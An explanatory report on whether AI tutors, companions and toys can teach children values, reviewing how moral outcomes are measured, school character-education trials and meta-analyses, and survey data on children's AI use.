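# Can AI Tutors Pass On Values to Children? What the Evidence Says

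## What counts as passing on a value, and how it is measured

Moral education is the deliberate effort to shape what children think is right and how they behave. Parents, schools and religious communities have done most of it. In the past few years, children have also begun to talk with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including tutors, companions and toys. Some people hope these systems will help children become honest and kind, while others fear they will teach children the wrong values. Few researchers have tested either possibility directly. Schools have tried to teach values for much longer, and trials of their programmes are the best available guide to what an AI system could plausibly achieve.

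Take an invented case. A nine-year-old is working on fractions with an AI tutor and mentions that she copied last night's homework from a friend. The tutor replies that handing in a friend's work as her own misleads her teacher, who will now think that she understands fractions, and it offers to go through the problems with her. That reply could change five different things:

- Knowledge: what she knows about honesty, for instance that copying can be a way of deceiving someone.
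- Judgement: how she judges copying. She may have thought it harmless, and may now call it wrong and be able to explain why.
- Caring: whether honesty matters to her, so that she would feel uneasy about copying even if nobody could find out.
- Behaviour: what she does next week, when homework is due again and the friend offers hers.
- Later life: what she does years afterwards, as a student with an essay to write or an employee with expenses to claim.

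A value is a lasting view of what is good or right that guides a person's judgements and choices. By that definition, a tutor that changes only what a child knows about honesty has not passed on the value. Character is broader and covers a person's settled dispositions to feel and act in certain ways, such as honesty or kindness. Educators often use the word even more broadly. *Effective Features and Practices that Support Character Development* (Berkowitz, Bier and McCauley, 2016) divides character into moral, performance, intellectual and civic kinds, so a programme that makes pupils more persistent can count as character education even if it does not change their honesty.

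Moral judgement is what a person says is right or wrong, and why, as distinct from what the person does. It also differs from knowing a social convention, a rule that holds only because a group has adopted it, such as standing in line. Homework involves both morality and convention. The teacher decides whether pupils may work together, but passing off someone else's work as one's own deceives the teacher whatever the rule is. If the girl learns only that copying is against the rules, she has learned a convention, and she may see nothing wrong with copying where no rule forbids it.

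In its review of character education, the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, sorted pupils' results into similar categories: understanding values, caring about them and enacting them. "Understanding" covers both knowledge and judgement, and "enacting" covers behaviour at any time from the end of a programme onwards. The five levels split both of these categories, because a child can know what honesty means and still think copying is fine, and a child who behaves well a week after a programme may not do so a year later.

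What children say they should share can differ widely from what they do share. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave 102 children aged three to eight four scented stickers each. Some children could give any number to another child, while others were asked how many they should give. At every age, children said they should give about half. Those who could actually give stickers away gave an average of 0.5 at ages three and four, 1.15 at five and six, and 1.71 at seven and eight. In the youngest group, 70% gave less than they thought another child ought to give, compared with 58% of the middle group and 24% of the oldest.

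Weak willpower does not seem to explain the gap. When Smith and colleagues asked a further 59 children to predict what they would give, the younger ones correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. They knew the rule and agreed that it applied to them, but did not intend to follow it. The researchers concluded that children give the rule more weight as they grow older, meaning that they come to care about it more. The groups were small (only 11 of the youngest children had a real choice), but the pattern suggests that a child's opinions are not a reliable guide to her behaviour.

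### Tutors, companions and toys

An AI tutor is a conversational system meant to help a child learn school subjects. A child usually opens it to work on a particular task. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of safety standards for products in schools, classes personal tutors as "digital assistants" that answer questions and guide learners through tasks. The Department expects suppliers to keep conversation prompts tied to learning and to avoid both phrases such as "I think" and drawing out personal disclosures. A tutor built to those standards could answer the girl who brings up her copying, but it would not ask how she feels about it.

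An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for friendship, role play or emotional support, often returning to the same character for weeks. The California Legislature's companion chatbot law, *CA SB243*, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this definition does not require the system to remember past conversations or start new ones itself. A child can therefore turn a general chatbot into a companion by the way she uses it.

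An AI toy is a physical toy that holds conversations using a language model, the kind of program that also runs chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes stuffed animals, robots and dolls that connect to the internet, answer questions and tell stories. Staff at the American non-profit tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and found that the makers presented all three as both educational tools and companions. The three kinds of system therefore overlap, and they differ more in purpose and typical use than in technology.

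Most of what researchers know about teaching values comes from programmes taught by a teacher who sees the pupils every day, so it may not fully apply to AI tutors. The older products most similar to AI tutors are workbooks, videos and interactive CD-ROMs. The What Works Clearinghouse left these out of its review unless they were part of a wider programme, partly because it believed there was little research on their effects.

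### How researchers measure each level

Knowledge of a value is the easiest level to test. A researcher reads a child a short story and asks whether the character was honest, or asks the child to explain what "honest" means. A child could pass by repeating what the tutor said five minutes earlier, and a child with a small vocabulary might fail despite understanding honesty well enough in practice.

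Researchers measure judgement with dilemma questionnaires, short stories in which every choice has a moral cost. For example, a boy whose mother is in hospital begs to copy his friend's homework, and the child is asked whether the friend should let him. Scorers look at the answer and often more closely at the reasons, which favours children who talk well. *What Technology Can and Cannot Do to Support Assessment of Non-cognitive Skills* cites studies in which people's answers about hypothetical situations differed from their behaviour in similar real ones.

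Caring is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Most researchers use self-report, in which a child reads a statement such as "I feel bad when I tell a lie" and marks how well it fits her. *Evaluation Instrument Summary & Measures* (2020) is the questionnaire pack from a large US trial of character programmes. In it, children rate their own altruism, empathy and aggression, and say how acceptable they find aggression. These scales cover caring, judgement and behaviour, but all the answers come from the same child, so a child who wants to look good could improve every score.

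Psychologists call the wish to give answers that make one look good social desirability bias. Education Next's *The Limitations of Self-Report Measures of Non-Cognitive Skills* treats it as an obvious weakness of questionnaires, since a pupil can fake the answers. The bias is a particular problem in moral education because lessons on honesty also teach pupils which answers adults approve of. Comparing pupils who had the lessons with pupils who didn't would cancel out the bias only if it were equal in both groups, so the first group's scores can rise while its honesty stays the same. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring Character* (2017), the methodologist Noel Card made the general point that researchers have to establish that a programme changed the character trait itself and not merely the measurement of it.

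Self-report can also hide improvement, because pupils rate themselves against the standards of the people around them, a problem known as reference bias. *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* gives the example of pupils at popular US charter schools, who reported more minutes of homework than other pupils but did not rate themselves as more self-regulated. A girl who has just learned to take honesty seriously might likewise mark herself down for small lies she used to ignore.

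Researchers can avoid relying on the child's own account by asking a parent or teacher, or by watching what the child does. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues, 2022) compared pupils' own ratings, teachers' ratings and a behavioural task among 3,997 French pupils in the first years of secondary school. In the nine-minute task, pupils chose between solving sums and watching entertaining videos. Teachers' ratings were the most closely related to school records of lateness, absence and punishment (correlations of 0.40 to 0.47, against 0.13 to 0.27 for pupils' own ratings and 0.15 for the task), and best predicted pupils' discipline the following year. Yet 65% of the 114 researchers polled before the comparison had ranked a behavioural task above questionnaires from pupils or teachers. The study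 covered self-control and persistence, not honesty or kindness, but it is a good reason not to dismiss an adult's daily knowledge of a child, or to trust a short observation too far.

That advantage shrinks when teachers rate the results of a programme they delivered themselves. They know which pupils had the lessons, and they have put months of work into them while looking for signs of kindness or honesty, so their ratings can be biased even when made in good faith. Using raters who do not know which group a child belongs to would reduce this bias, but that is difficult when a whole school takes part and posters about respect on its walls reveal the group. Some AI toys have a similar problem because they send parents "insights" into the child's development, so the product that talks with the child also assesses her. Common Sense Media found these reports frequently inaccurate.

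Direct observation is still useful because it shows what children do when acting on a value means giving something up. The sticker task measures sharing, and a researcher can measure cheating by leaving a child alone with a puzzle and an answer sheet and recording whether she looks. But the children in the sticker task chose in front of an adult, which may have made them more generous, and a single choice is weak evidence of how anyone usually behaves. AI tutors could collect longer records. The Department for Education expects products to detect when a learner pastes text into an answer box instead of writing her own. A fall in pasting would be evidence about behaviour, though a child who knows about the check can copy by retyping.

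The scales are often weak. In *Survey of Outcomes Measurement in Research on Character Education Programs*, Person, Moiduddin and colleagues (2009) found 95 different scales in the research on 36 US programmes. Researchers had written 46 of them for the study in which they appeared. For 33 scales, they reported nothing on reliability, which is whether a measure gives consistent results. Studies of only five programmes had any information on validity, which is whether a scale measures what it is supposed to measure. Card warned that discarding the questions that fit poorly with the rest can leave a consistent measure of the wrong thing. When each team measures honesty in its own way, two studies that disagree may have measured different things.

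### Trials and effect sizes

Even a perfect measure could not show that the tutor caused a change, because children change anyway. In the sticker study, the oldest children gave more than three times as many stickers as the youngest, though none had taken part in a programme. Researchers therefore need to know how the children would have changed without the tutor.

A randomised trial addresses this by randomly assigning children to a programme or a comparison group. With enough children, the two groups start out alike on average, so the comparison group shows how the children in the programme would have turned out without it. Dropout can undermine this comparison because the children who leave may differ from those who stay. The What Works Clearinghouse asked for extra evidence that the groups still matched if more than 20% of the sample had left, or if the dropout rates of the two groups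 differed by more than 7 percentage points.

School researchers often run cluster trials, which assign whole schools at random, because a school can hardly change its ethos for half a class and pupils in one room would pass the lessons on to each other. These trials have less statistical power than trials that assign pupils individually, because pupils in the same school resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 20 schools of 50 pupils and ρ at 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. AI tutors would allow cheaper trials, since a company can give each child a different version, although classmates would still tell each other what their tutors said.

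Berkowitz and colleagues argue that randomised trials suit character education badly, because it works when a head teacher champions it and the staff believe in it, and researchers can't randomly assign belief. The objection has some merit, since a trial in reluctant schools may underestimate what a committed school can do. But a trial does measure the effect of offering a programme, including to people who use it half-heartedly, and ministries and companies are usually deciding whether to offer one. The looser designs that Berkowitz and colleagues accept can overestimate a programme's effect, because schools that choose it eagerly may have been better to begin with.

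To compare trials that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, written d or g (g includes a correction for small samples). It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. For example, if children in the comparison group average 50 points on an honesty questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 10, and children in the programme average 52.4, the effect size is 2.4 ÷ 10, or 0.24. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average child in the programme scores higher than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. The groups still overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen child from the programme will outscore a randomly chosen child from the comparison group only about 57% of the time.

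The figure is realistic. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found an average effect of 0.24 across 214 studies, and a smaller one after correcting for selective publication. What Works Clearinghouse's *Character Education* (2007) called an average effect of 0.25 or more "substantively important". Neither number means much unless the reader knows which level was measured, since an effect of 0.24 on a knowledge test is a far smaller achievement than the same effect on cheating.

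### Transfer and fade-out

Transfer means that something learned in one setting changes behaviour in another. If a girl stops copying her fractions homework but still blames her brother for a cup she broke, she has picked up a habit about homework rather than a value of honesty, which would also show at home. Researchers can test for transfer only by measuring behaviour in a setting the programme never mentioned.

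Fade-out is when a programme's effect shrinks after the programme ends. The comparison group shows where the programme's children would have been without it, so once the gap between the groups has closed, those children are no better off on that measure than if the programme had never run. Some educators prefer the more positive description that the other children catch up, but Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) reject that reading.

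*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, by Hart, Bailey and colleagues, pooled 86 randomised trials with 56,662 participants. It found that effects of a given size lasted about equally well for both kinds of skill over six to twelve months. After one to two years, effects on social and emotional skills had, if anything, lasted less well. *Timing Matters*, an article on reading progress, cites persistence rates for cognitive skills from a broad meta-analysis, with 45% of the initial effect remaining after six to twelve months and 18% after one to two years. At those rates, an effect of 0.24 would shrink to about 0.11 and then 0.04, and the average child would fall from the 59th percentile to the 54th and then the 52nd. These estimates are slightly too low, because Hart and colleagues also found a small lasting benefit that the initial effect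 did not predict.

Later life is the level with the least evidence. In *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found 29 childhood programmes, from nurse visits to substance-use prevention, whose researchers had followed randomly assigned participants into adulthood. The effects on adult outcomes averaged about 0.04 standard deviations, and a programme's early results only loosely predicted its adult ones. A strong result after a week is therefore weak evidence of an effect in later life, though an early effect that fades does not rule out some later benefit. Nobody can yet know how AI tutors affect children's adult values, because chatbots built on large language models reached the general public in late 2022, and a child who was nine then is about thirteen now.

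## What trials of school moral education have found

In the 1920s, researchers began testing whether children act on what they know about honesty. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May led the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published its work on cheating and lying as *Studies in Deceit* (Hartshorne, May and colleagues, 1928). They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat in situations where they seemed unlikely to be caught. In one method, pupils took an ordinary test and handed in their papers, and the researchers secretly recorded the answers. The pupils then got their papers back with an answer key and marked their own work, so the researchers could tell who had changed their answers. Other tests gave children chances to cheat in party games, athletic contests or work at home.

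The problem of transfer first appeared in Hartshorne and May's tests, where cheating depended heavily on the situation. A child who altered answers in class was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat at a game, and correlations between different kinds of test were typically around 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of separate habits, each tied to its own circumstances, and that few children are honest or dishonest in general.

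A single act is a poor measure of anyone, so the finding is easy to overstate. If single tests correlate at r, a standard formula gives the correlation between two totals of k tests each as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.2 and ten tests in each total, that is 0.71. Children may therefore differ quite reliably in overall honesty, even though their behaviour on one occasion is a poor guide to their behaviour on the next. To find out whether a programme made children more honest, researchers need many observations in different settings. Collecting these is expensive, and few have tried.

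The Inquiry also concluded that the traditional direct methods of character education, in which adults tell children which virtues to have, were ineffective. That conclusion was weaker than the finding on consistency because it did not come from a trial that randomly assigned children to lessons. American schools went on using a mixture of methods. Hartshorne and May's approach to measurement has held up better. They wrote separate tests of what children knew about right and wrong, described in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927), so they could compare a child's standards with her conduct. The large trials since then have mostly asked people about children's conduct instead of observing it.

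### Seven programmes in 84 schools

By the early 2000s, American schools could choose from dozens of character programmes but had little sound evidence about which ones worked. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention therefore paid for a joint test of seven, known as the Social and Character Development trial. At each of seven sites, a research team randomly assigned 10 to 18 schools either to adopt a programme or to carry on as before (Institute's account, reposted by the Falcon Project, 2012). An outside contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, applied the same measures and analysis at every site. It followed one year group of 6,660 pupils at 84 schools from the start of third grade in autumn 2004, when they were about eight, to the end of fifth grade in spring 2007.

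The seven programmes were typical of what schools were buying, according to *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010). They were Positive Action, Second Step, Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies (PATHS), the 4Rs, Love in a Big World, the Academic and Behavioral Competencies Program and the Competence Support Program. Love in a Big World was the most like a traditional course in the virtues. Teachers led 30 weeks of reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty, responsibility and self-control, and the school added assemblies and service projects. Other programmes focused more on preventing violence or on social and emotional skills. School staff delivered all seven to every pupil, not only those in trouble.

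Mathematica tracked 20 outcomes in four groups: social and emotional development, behaviour, academic results and views of the school. Youth Today's *Report questions the value of character education* (2010) lists altruism, empathy, aggression and minor delinquency among them, and says the researchers questioned pupils, parents, teachers and principals. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Social and Character Development* adds that the teams surveyed children, parents and teachers at the start of third grade, so the analysts could adjust for differences that existed before the programmes began. The outcomes therefore covered caring and behaviour, but they were measured through reports from people who mostly knew whether their school had a programme. Such reports tend to make a programme look better than it is, which makes the result more striking.

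*Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Social and Character Development Research Consortium, 2010) found no difference between pupils in the two sets of schools in social and emotional competence, behaviour, academic performance or views of the school. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one comparison in twenty is significant by chance even when a programme has no effect, so a long list of comparisons will usually contain a few apparent successes. The report's abstract, which credits Ruby and Doolittle (2010), gives the counts needed to check for this. The expected numbers below are 5% of each total.

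| Analysis | Comparisons | Expected by luck | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven programmes together, year by year | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Each programme alone, year by year | 420 | 21 | 16 (9 good, 7 bad) |
| Each programme alone, growth over three years | 126 | 6 | 6 (2 good, 4 bad) |
| By gender, year by year | 54 | 3 | 8 |
| By pupils' initial risk, year by year | 270 | 14 | 41 |

The single-programme results look like noise, with good and bad effects in nearly equal numbers. Sparks reports that after one year, pupils in the Love in a Big World programme scored higher on altruism and on support for their teachers. By the third year those gains had gone, and the pupils felt less safe and less engaged with learning than pupils in the comparison schools. A company that stopped measuring after one year could therefore have advertised the programme as a success. The analysts ran so many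 comparisons, however, that neither the early benefit nor the later harm deserves much confidence.

The last two rows are harder to dismiss because they contain about three times as many significant results as chance would produce. Ruby and Doolittle still concluded that the programmes had not improved outcomes for any particular subgroup. The excess may mean that the programmes helped some children and harmed others, which matters for an AI tutor that talks to each child alone. It could also arise because the outcomes overlap, so that one chance difference between groups appears in several results.

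### The objections to that result

Mark Greenberg, a prevention researcher at Pennsylvania State University who had studied PATHS, defended the programmes, telling Sparks that effects are hard to see when 80% of pupils have no behaviour problems to reduce. Allen Ruby, the report's co-author, answered that the local teams had agreed to the sample and design in advance because they expected the programmes to help everyone. If only pupils with behaviour problems can benefit, a school would do better to bring in staff to work with them, which is a different kind of programme. Greenberg's point applies more to fighting than to honesty or generosity, where most children have room to improve.

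Others said that three years was too short. Brian Flay of Oregon State University, who led the research on Positive Action in Chicago, argued that effects take a while to become significant in poor, high-risk neighbourhoods. Joseph Mazzola, who ran the Character Education Partnership, said lasting results take three years or more. This could be right, but then most moral education would also be too short, because it lasts far less time than the three school years these programmes had with the same children.

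It is fairer to criticise the trial for being too small, though this applies only to its tests of individual programmes. If 5% of the variation in scores lies between schools, 6,660 pupils in 84 schools provide about as much information as 1,350 independent pupils. A trial of that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. A single site such as Chicago, with 14 schools and some 500 pupils, has the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4. Both figures are rough, and adjusting for pupils' starting scores would make smaller effects detectable. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from any one programme, but it would probably have detected an average effect across all seven as large as the 0.24 that Brown and colleagues calculated for character education in general.

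The most interesting defence is that the comparison schools taught character too. *Character Education: An Embarrassment of Riches?*, also by Sparks, reports that between 86% and 90% of teachers in those schools described some classroom activity aimed at one of the trial's six goals, such as preventing violence or encouraging tolerance. Joan Duffell, whose organisation makes Second Step, was pleased that the practice had become so common but admitted that it makes good research hard. In On Board's *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (2010), an investigator at the Buffalo site similarly described strategies that schools there shared whether or not they had the programme. She also said that the seven findings needed replication.

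The figures support this defence only in part. Between 68% and 72% of teachers in the programme schools used activities that belonged to a schoolwide programme, compared with 20% to 36% in the comparison schools. The trial did therefore create a large difference in organised teaching, and that difference had no visible effect on the pupils. Schools that followed their programme more closely did no better than schools that followed it loosely, which is not what one would expect if the programmes were potent but diluted. (That comparison is weaker than the main one, since nobody assigned schools to be conscientious.)

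The defence does clarify that the trial compared a packaged programme plus ordinary schooling with ordinary schooling alone. We therefore can't use it to draw conclusions about children who receive no moral education, if such children exist. This is the right comparison for most decisions, because a school that buys a programme already has teachers who tell pupils to share and to admit when they have done wrong. Likewise, a child who gets an AI tutor already has parents, friends and teachers, so the tutor's contribution is whatever it adds to theirs.

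The extra teaching may have achieved so little because the programmes added lessons and activities on values such as respect but did not change how teachers behaved. In *Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education* (2010), Sparks reports no improvement in teachers' attitudes or in routine practices such as involving pupils in decisions, which many educators think help to form character. Her longer article reports that teachers did not model polite behaviour any more than before. The trial is evidence against relying on lessons alone, but it cannot show whether changing teachers' behaviour would have worked.

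### Positive Action

Positive Action, one of the seven, has a better record elsewhere. Carol Allred founded and owns the programme, and her husband, Flay, led several of the main trials. The programme's theory is that good actions make children feel good about themselves, and that noticing this feeling leads them to think and act well again. Lessons cover health, self-management, getting along with others, honesty and self-improvement. The honesty unit covers telling the truth, admitting mistakes and not blaming others. *Positive Action*, an entry in the University of Colorado Boulder's Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development registry of prevention programmes, lists about 140 lessons of 15 minutes in each primary grade, or some 35 hours a year. Posters, assemblies, tokens and certificates reinforce the lessons throughout the school.

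The registry reviewed eight studies and judged that two met its standards, both by the developer's own team. In the first, 20 schools in Hawaii formed ten matched pairs, and one school in each pair used the programme. Fifth-graders in the programme schools were much less likely to report substance use, violence or sexual activity, and their teachers also reported less violence. The ratios comparing the two groups ranged from 0.24 for pupils' reports of sexual activity to 0.54 for teachers' reports of violence, where 1 would mean no difference. Effects this large would be unusual for any school programme. School records also showed better reading and mathematics scores and fewer absences in the programme schools.

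The way the schools joined the trial is a reason for caution. The researchers assigned schools by lot before recruiting them, so head teachers knew whether they would get the programme when they decided whether to take part. The trial began with 19 groups of similar schools. Whenever one school in a group refused, the rest did too, and the researchers abandoned nine groups. The remaining schools looked alike on test scores, poverty and discipline, but heads who agree to run a demanding programme may differ from heads who agree to fill in questionnaires for payment. The analysis of fifth-graders' behaviour also did not adjust for how the pupils had behaved at the start.

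The second study took place in 14 Chicago schools and was also one of the seven sites in the federal trial. This time the schools agreed to take part before they were randomly assigned, which is a sounder method. After three years, Flay's team calculated that pupils in the programme schools reported 31% less substance use, 36% less serious violence and 41% less bullying. But Mathematica analysed data from the same schools over the same three years and found no significant effects.

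Flay gave the registry four reasons for the discrepancy: Mathematica had evaluated Positive Action together with six other programmes, the site had few schools, the federal analysis used only some of the outcomes and years, and its statistical models assumed scores on a bell curve. The last point is a good one. Most ten-year-olds score zero on a count of violent acts such as carrying a knife, and a model built for such counts will fit better. The small number of schools was a real problem too, because it gave the analysis low statistical power. But a team that is free to pick the measures, models and years that suit a programme can find an effect that is not there, even with honest intentions. Mathematica, which had no programme to sell, had fixed its approach for all seven sites.

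Flay's team later followed the Chicago pupils to eighth grade and found benefits on many more measures, including suspensions and bullying as reported by parents, but no significant effect on the two teacher measures of problem behaviour. So many families had moved by then that only 131 of the roughly 590 original pupils were still in the study, and the other pupils had joined later. The fall in suspensions is useful evidence because it does not depend on what pupils say about themselves, but it does depend on what staff decide to punish, and the programme trains staff to be more positive.

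On one measure, the improvement was a slower decline in how good children claimed to be. Pupils read 51 statements about good behaviour and said how often each was true of them, and their score was the percentage they marked "all of the time". Between the start and the end, the average fell from 64 to 44 in the programme schools and from 68 to 40 in the comparison schools, an effect size of 0.41 after allowing for the difference at the start. The programme may have slowed a real decline in behaviour. Children may also become more candid or self-critical as they grow up, and weekly lessons on positive actions may have kept the approved answers fresh in their minds.

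Results from outside the two certified studies are much less impressive. In Belize, 12 primary schools taught a version that teachers could adapt, and 12 received help with mathematics instead. After a year, the two groups differed significantly on only one of 15 measures, three for younger pupils and twelve for older ones. Younger pupils in the programme schools reported more positive behaviour. An independent evaluation in North Carolina compared one county that used the programme in its middle schools with another that did not. Self-esteem rose, aggression did not change, and symptoms of anxiety and depression may have worsened. A later analysis found no overall benefit a year after the programme ended, and slightly more drinking among pupils with more years of it. The two counties differed from the start, so it is uncertain whether the programme caused the gains or the harms. The studies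 suggest that Positive Action might work in willing schools when the developer is closely involved, but other teams have not reproduced the large effects.

### Pooling the studies

Reviews that combine many studies give more hopeful results than the federal trial, which on its own might suggest that schools cannot teach values at all. Brown and colleagues pooled 214 studies, dating up to 2017, with 307,512 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28). That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not how much results varied between studies, so it does not mean that a school can count on getting 0.19 from whichever programme it picks.

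One reason this figure differs from the federal result is selective publication. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which raises the published average. Brown and colleagues found signs of this, though their average was still above zero after they corrected for it. The federal trial didn't have this problem because the government had paid for it and was going to publish the results whatever they were.

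The review's average also combines very different programmes and outcomes. Its definition of character education includes mentoring, problem-solving courses and discussions of moral dilemmas as well as schoolwide programmes. Single-session programmes had larger effects than longer ones, but there were few studies of them. The difference is more likely to arise because researchers test a single session straight afterwards, on whatever it covered, than because one lesson does more for a child's character than a year of them. The review is good evidence that some programmes shift some measures, but the federal trial is a better guide to what happens when ordinary schools adopt a well-known programme and an outsider checks the results.

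A second review had a narrower subject and a stricter standard of evidence, including only randomised trials of ethics teaching. Geetanjali Basarkod of the Australian Catholic University and colleagues combined 92 trials, with 12,693 students in 20 countries, from primary school to university. *Research shows ethics education teaches kids right from wrong* (Noetel and Basarkod, 2026) describes the results. In 54 of the trials, a comparison group had no ethics lessons, and the others compared one kind of teaching with another. Students who had lessons became better at recognising that a situation raises an ethical issue (moral sensitivity). They also gave better reasons for their judgements and were more inclined to put doing the right thing first (moral motivation). About four trials in five showed a meaningful benefit.

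*Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of an earlier version of the review, covered 66 trials and 9,978 students. Across the 45 trials with a comparison group, the average effect was 0.54, more than twice the figure for character education generally. An effect of that size would move an average student from the 50th to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group. The final review added 26 trials, so its estimate may differ.

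Ethics lessons do much better than the seven schoolwide programmes, probably in part because their tests closely match what was taught. A student who has spent a term explaining why breaking a promise is wrong gets better at explaining it. That is a real gain in judgement, but researchers in the federal trial asked about fights and kindness in the playground. Age could matter too, since the review includes university students, who can follow arguments that an eight-year-old could not.

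Small trials may also account for some of the difference. The 92 trials averaged 138 students each, and the federal trial alone had about half as many students as all of them combined. With 138 students in two equal groups, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is about 0.33 or more, even when the trial assigns students individually. If small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, the published ones will almost inevitably show large effects. It would take many unpublished trials to bring 0.54 down to zero, but the true figure could well be lower.

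The review did not measure students' long-term behavior. Noetel and Basarkod point out that people who reason better about morality are also more likely to help others and resist peer pressure, and less likely to be delinquent. These associations do not show that raising a child's reasoning score will change what she does, because intelligence, a stable home or growing older could improve both reasoning and behavior. The children in the sticker experiment kept the stickers even though they already reasoned correctly about sharing.

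Teaching method made a clear difference. Programmes built around student discussion worked well, while those that relied on lectures and readings "did not show clear evidence of effectiveness", according to CathNews's report on the university's announcement. The trials may have missed a small effect. Still, the comparison is stronger than most in this field because some of the trials randomly assigned students to different teaching methods. In the preprint, 38 such trials pointed the same way. Hartshorne and May had reached a similar conclusion about direct instruction from much weaker evidence. An AI tutor that gave short moral lessons between exercises would be using the method with the least support, although, unlike a lecture, it could let the child respond.

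### Newer programmes and weak designs

Evaluations of several newer school programmes have the same measurement problems that make the older results hard to interpret. In a pilot of values teaching in 70 schools in Ghana, pupils' knowledge of the values rose. Their attitude scores were near-perfect before the first lesson, which left little room for improvement and probably reflected social desirability bias. The evidence on behaviour came from the pupils' own accounts. An evaluation of Learn Kind, a kindness programme, relied on ratings by the teachers who had taught it. A trial of another programme, Passport to Success, found no effect.

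These weaknesses are common. *Análisis de las condiciones y estrategias didácticas de evaluación*, a systematic review of how researchers assess ethical learning, found that 85% of studies had no control group and 66% did not test students both before and after the teaching. In 81% of the studies, the programme lasted less than a year. In 59%, most participants were adults, which limits how far the results apply to a nine-year-old. About two-thirds of the studies assessed cognitive aspects of ethics, roughly what students know and how they reason. The typical study of moral education therefore could not show that the teaching caused any change, and would not have detected a change in behaviour.

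Studies of moral education have long favoured measuring thought over conduct. *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education*, published by ASCD, an American association of educators, reviewed research on the two approaches that dominated the 1960s and 1970s. Studies of moral dilemma discussions measured only the stage of moral reasoning a pupil had reached. Studies of values clarification, in which teachers helped pupils work out their own values without telling them which were right, measured many outcomes, including behaviour related to values. For any given outcome, seldom more than 20% of the studies found the change that the approach predicted. The synthesis concluded that this research was of little help to anyone who mainly wanted to change how pupils behave.

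### Results by level of change

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they measure outcomes at different levels. Ethics lessons improve reasoning and schoolwide programmes mostly fail to improve conduct, and both can be true of the same children. The average from Brown and colleagues mixes several levels, so it does not fit in any single row below. Moral sensitivity appears under judgement because a child has to notice that copying raises a question before she can judge it. Moral motivation appears under caring, although a student who says she would put honesty first has not yet had to give anything up for it.

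| Level | What the studies found | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It rose in the Ghana pilot. | This is the easiest level to change, and a child can pass by repeating the lesson. |
| Judgement | Students recognised ethical issues more often and gave better reasons, especially after discussion (Noetel and Basarkod). | Fairly good: 54 randomised trials had comparison groups, but most trials were small and the tests were close to the teaching. |
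| Caring | Ethics lessons raised moral motivation (Noetel and Basarkod). The federal trial found no overall gain in social and emotional development (Ruby and Doolittle). | The results conflict, and researchers depend largely on what pupils say about themselves. |
| Behaviour | Seven schoolwide programmes had no overall effect over three years (Ruby and Doolittle). Positive Action reduced reported violence and bullying in its developer's trials, but had little effect in Belize (Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development). | The null result comes from the largest and most independent trial. The positive ones rest mainly on reports and on a team with a stake in the programme. |
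| Later life | The Chicago study of Positive Action stopped at eighth grade, and the review of ethics lessons did not measure long-run behaviour. | These studies provide no evidence about adult values. |

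## How much contact children have with AI tutors, companions and toys

An AI system can pass on values only to children who use it. The schools in the federal trial had their pupils in class for three years, but nothing guarantees that children will use an AI system they are offered. Children use general chatbots a lot, while they make very little use of the AI tutors that researchers have followed in schools.

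### What children say they use

For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 86% had used AI and 24% used it every day. These figures include the AI summaries that appear above search results, so some of these children may never have talked with an AI system, and the figures for chatbots and learning tools are more useful here.

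| Use of AI | Age 9–12 | Age 13–15 | Age 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses any kind of AI daily | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| Has ever used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Has ever used an AI learning tool, such as Khanmigo | 31% | 41% | 47% |
| Has discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (AI users only) | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Fun was the most common purpose (89% of AI users), followed by schoolwork (85%). Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar mix among Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, when 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for entertainment. Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens* reposted Pew's figures by product, in which 64% used chatbots, 28% used them daily and only 9% used Character.ai, an app built around role play with invented characters. Most children who treat an AI system as a companion are therefore probably talking to a general-purpose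 chatbot.

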